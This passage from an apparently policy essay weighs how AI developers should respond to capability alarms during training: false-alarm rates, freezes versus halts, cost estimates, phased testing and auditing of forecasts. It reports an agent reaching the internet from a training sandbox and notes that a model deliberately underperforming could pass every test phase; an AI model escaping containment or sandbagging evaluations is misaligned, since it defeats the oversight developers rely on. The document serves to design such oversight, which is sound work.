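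The guarantee depends on assumptions about the errors that real data can badly violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) used a monitor of this family to control automatic corrections to forecasting models. On artificial data that met the assumptions, the monitor raised a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real data streams, it went off in all 135 runs with uncontaminated data, when the guarantee would have allowed about seven. Successive errors in real data are often related, as they are across checkpoints, where a forecast that is 3 points too low at one checkpoint will probably be too low at the next. The running product can't distinguish that mistake from a model that has started learning unusually fast.

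The response to the alarms made things worse. Each alarm caused the system to adapt more aggressively, and at one point its error was 12 times as large as that of the same system without the monitor. Han and Qu conclude that the system lacked a response that does limited harm when the alarm is wrong. Before relying on an alarm, a developer should test it on several past runs that turned out to be harmless and count how often it goes off.

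Easily obtained substitutes for real test scores may not work well. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three standard change-detection methods on training signals that need no answer key. Even the best combinations, chosen in hindsight, gave a timely alarm in only 9 of the 26 runs where the model got worse. They also gave false alarms in some runs where the model didn't get worse.

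### An alarm that passed blind tests

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) presents an alarm close to the one described here, built for a harmless skill in small models, copying repeated text. This skill requires the pair of attention heads that Olsson and colleagues studied. The alarm goes off when the first head of the pair forms, and it forecasts that the skill will appear 825 to 1,125 training steps later.

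Howe fitted the rule to 30 two-layer models, recorded it publicly, and then trained new models. The rule's forecast was right for all 10 models of a wider design and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. An alarm based on the training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the original models would learn the skill, but it gave a typical warning of only 50 steps, compared with 975 for the rule.

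Howe also trained models that could not learn the skill, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off for these models. But when Howe designed a language in which the first head was useful for something else, the alarm went off in all 10 runs where the skill could not form. Also requiring an early sign of the skill in the model's behaviour removed those false alarms. Ten runs without a false alarm are weak evidence, though, since they are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26 percent.

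A frontier developer can't copy much of this, because it knows of no precursor to a skill such as planning a cyberattack and can't afford dozens of full-size runs. It also changes its training methods often. In Howe's separate experiments on grokking, the combination of signals that best avoided false alarms in ordinary runs stopped giving useful warning when the training method changed. Until someone builds a better alarm for frontier models, developers should respond to an alarm mainly with cheap precautions and more tests.

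### Four responses

Whether ordinary review would come too late depends on how the harm could happen. While reviewers work, someone could steal the checkpoint, staff could give it to agents with access to important systems, or further training could make the model more dangerous. During reinforcement learning (RL), the model may also have tools and be able to cause harm itself, whereas in pretraining it only predicts text.

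| Response | What it prevents | Cost | How easily the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test more often | The model crossing a danger threshold unnoticed | Extra chips and staff time | Immediately |
| Restrict access and internal use | Theft, misuse and harm through tools | Slower research and more monitoring | In hours to weeks, one use at a time |
| Freeze | Further gains during testing, and harm through tools in RL training | Idle chips and a few days' delay | Easily, from the saved checkpoint |
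| Halt | Further gains until the developer meets stated conditions | Weeks or months of delay, and possibly a lost lead | With difficulty, because someone must judge whether the conditions are met |

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers investigate a significant jump in a risky area immediately, then tighten security and access if further tests confirm it. There is a good case for tightening access first. Restrictions imposed after the investigation can't undo a theft that happened during it, and the developer can lift early restrictions if a broken test turns out to have caused the apparent jump.

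OpenAI restricted Astra before confirming that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows how selective such restrictions can be. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company first stopped all frontier model runs on its research machines in which the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. By mid-August, some training and testing of Astra met the new rules, but much of the other work was still on hold. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

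The company also set a 30-minute deadline for alarms about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish in that time that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is reasonable for a breach, because staff can often learn quickly from logs what the model did. Checking a surprising score takes even a well-prepared developer a day or two, so the same deadline would turn almost every capability alarm into an automatic freeze.

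The fourth premise is therefore strongest for RL and for tests that give the model tools. An automatic stop makes sense there if it responds to what the model does. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Developers should rehearse such stops. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox.

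The case for an immediate halt is much weaker during pretraining, because cutting access to the model deals with most of the immediate danger. The remaining risk is that the model becomes too capable before the tests are finished. A few more days of training will rarely matter if the model is far from a danger threshold, but might if it has just jumped to within a few points of one.

### What a freeze has to prevent

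A freeze is worth its cost if

chance of danger × harm averted when the danger is real > cost of the freeze

Suppose a run costs $5 million a day and the developer freezes it for three days, at a cost of $15 million. In the earlier example, the chance of danger after an alarm with a 10 percent false-alarm rate was roughly 7.5 percent. At that chance, the freeze is worth its cost if it averts more than $200 million of harm when the danger is real. The threshold falls to about $33 million if the chance is 45 percent and rises to $750 million if it is 2 percent.

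The harm a freeze averts is usually much less than the size of the disaster. If a disaster would cost $10 billion and the freeze makes it 2 percentage points less likely, the freeze averts $200 million on average, just enough to cover its cost. The freeze also has to be compared with cheaper precautions. If restricting access would already prevent 90 percent of the harm, the freeze can prevent only the remaining tenth, so the total harm at stake would have to exceed $2 billion for the freeze to be worthwhile.

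The $5 million a day is an assumption. For comparison, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts' estimates that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A freeze might cost less than assumed if the developer can use the idle chips to test the checkpoint.

The total cost of freezes depends on the false-alarm rate. With 40 independent tests and an alarm cutoff of 2 standard deviations, about 64 percent of ordinary checkpoints would set off at least one alarm. Freezing each time would mean about 16 freezes in a run of 25 checkpoints, totaling 48 days and $240 million. Raising the cutoff to 3.9 standard deviations would reduce the expected cost to about $750,000. A sensible plan could therefore use both cutoffs. The lower one would trigger a repeat test, and the higher one would trigger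 restrictions and, if the model is close to a danger threshold, a freeze.

A halt needs stronger evidence than a freeze because it costs more. A three-week halt would cost $105 million in idle computing alone. To justify that cost at a 7.5 percent chance of danger, it would have to avert $1.4 billion of harm if the danger were real. The main reason to freeze first is that tests during the freeze could raise the chance to 50 percent, and then averting $210 million of harm would be enough. A three-day freeze should be long enough to check an automated result, but not for experts to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The plan should state who can extend the freeze and what evidence they would need. Otherwise, an inconclusive result could turn the freeze into a halt by default.

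### Phased testing

A test can cause harm, as OpenAI's test did at Hugging Face. A developer can reduce that risk by limiting what a new checkpoint can do until it has passed earlier tests.

In the first phase, the model might answer 100 hard multiple-choice questions while software forces every answer to be A, B, C or D. It has no tools, and its entire output contains at most 200 bits of information, about as much as 25 characters of text. If the score is close to the forecast, the model moves on to short written answers, then to running code on an isolated machine, and finally to long tasks with realistic tools. If the score is surprisingly high, evaluators keep the checkpoint from moving on while they investigate, but training doesn't have to stop.

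This order also saves money, because the most constrained tests tend to be the cheapest. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, similarly starts with cheap preliminary tests. OpenAI applies the same idea to a model's whole development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, testing their alignment around internal use, and adding further protections for public release.

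The restrictions make the early tests less informative. With 100 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the first phase will reliably catch only large jumps. A model may also do much better once it can reason in writing or use tools, so an ordinary first score doesn't prove the later tests are safe. Each phase needs enough containment for a model somewhat more capable than the previous results suggest. A model that deliberately underperforms could pass through every phase.

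Phased testing also offers little protection if RL training gives the model the same tools that the tests withhold. The developer would have to phase in the tools during training too, for instance by starting with tasks that need no network access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

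### Gaming, theft and competitors

A developer that wants to avoid alarms can file overly wide forecasts, such as a range of 25 to 60 when it expects 33 to 47. An auditor can catch this by counting the results that land above their ranges. If the expected rate is 2.5 percent, 1,000 comparisons should produce about 25, so a run with none is suspicious. Overlapping tests make the count vary more, but several runs in a row with almost none would be hard to explain.

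An auditor can also score each forecast. For a range meant to contain 95 percent of results, a standard penalty is

penalty = width of the range + 40 × distance of the result outside it

If the result is 40, the penalty is 14 points for the narrow range and 35 for the wide one. If the result is 52, the penalty for the narrow range is 214. Forecasters minimize their average penalty by reporting an honest range. This works only if a high penalty has consequences, such as an outside evaluator taking over the forecasts.

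Developers could also test less often or report averages that hide a jump. Averaging five checkpoints reduces noise, but a sudden 20-point gain at first raises the average by only 4 points. The plan should fix the testing schedule and require raw scores alongside averages. If the developer has to keep its checkpoints, outsiders can later test the ones it skipped. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a LessWrong post, proposes that outside assessors examine intermediate checkpoints, RL tasks and how the developer responded to warning signs. That would discourage gaming, although an assessment after the run could not prevent harm during it.

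Another objection is that stopping the run leaves the dangerous checkpoint intact, so someone could still steal it and staff could keep using it. This is a strong objection to a plan that only stops training, and the remedy is to restrict access to the checkpoint at the same time. Stopping the run can still prevent further training from producing a more dangerous checkpoint.

If one company pauses, its competitors may also carry on. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that people will need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge. Other companies may not agree that a pause is necessary. Anthropic maintained in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety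 standoff* (2026).

This matters little for a three-day freeze, which lengthens a 100-day run by 3 percent, but much more for a halt that lasts months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading companies, with governments changing incentives and helping to monitor compliance. Without such an agreement, a developer has to estimate how soon a rival will reach the same ability. If a rival will reach it in a month, a longer halt delays the ability's arrival in the world by only about a month, and much of the halt's value depends on what defenders can do in that time, such as fixing software flaws the model has already found.
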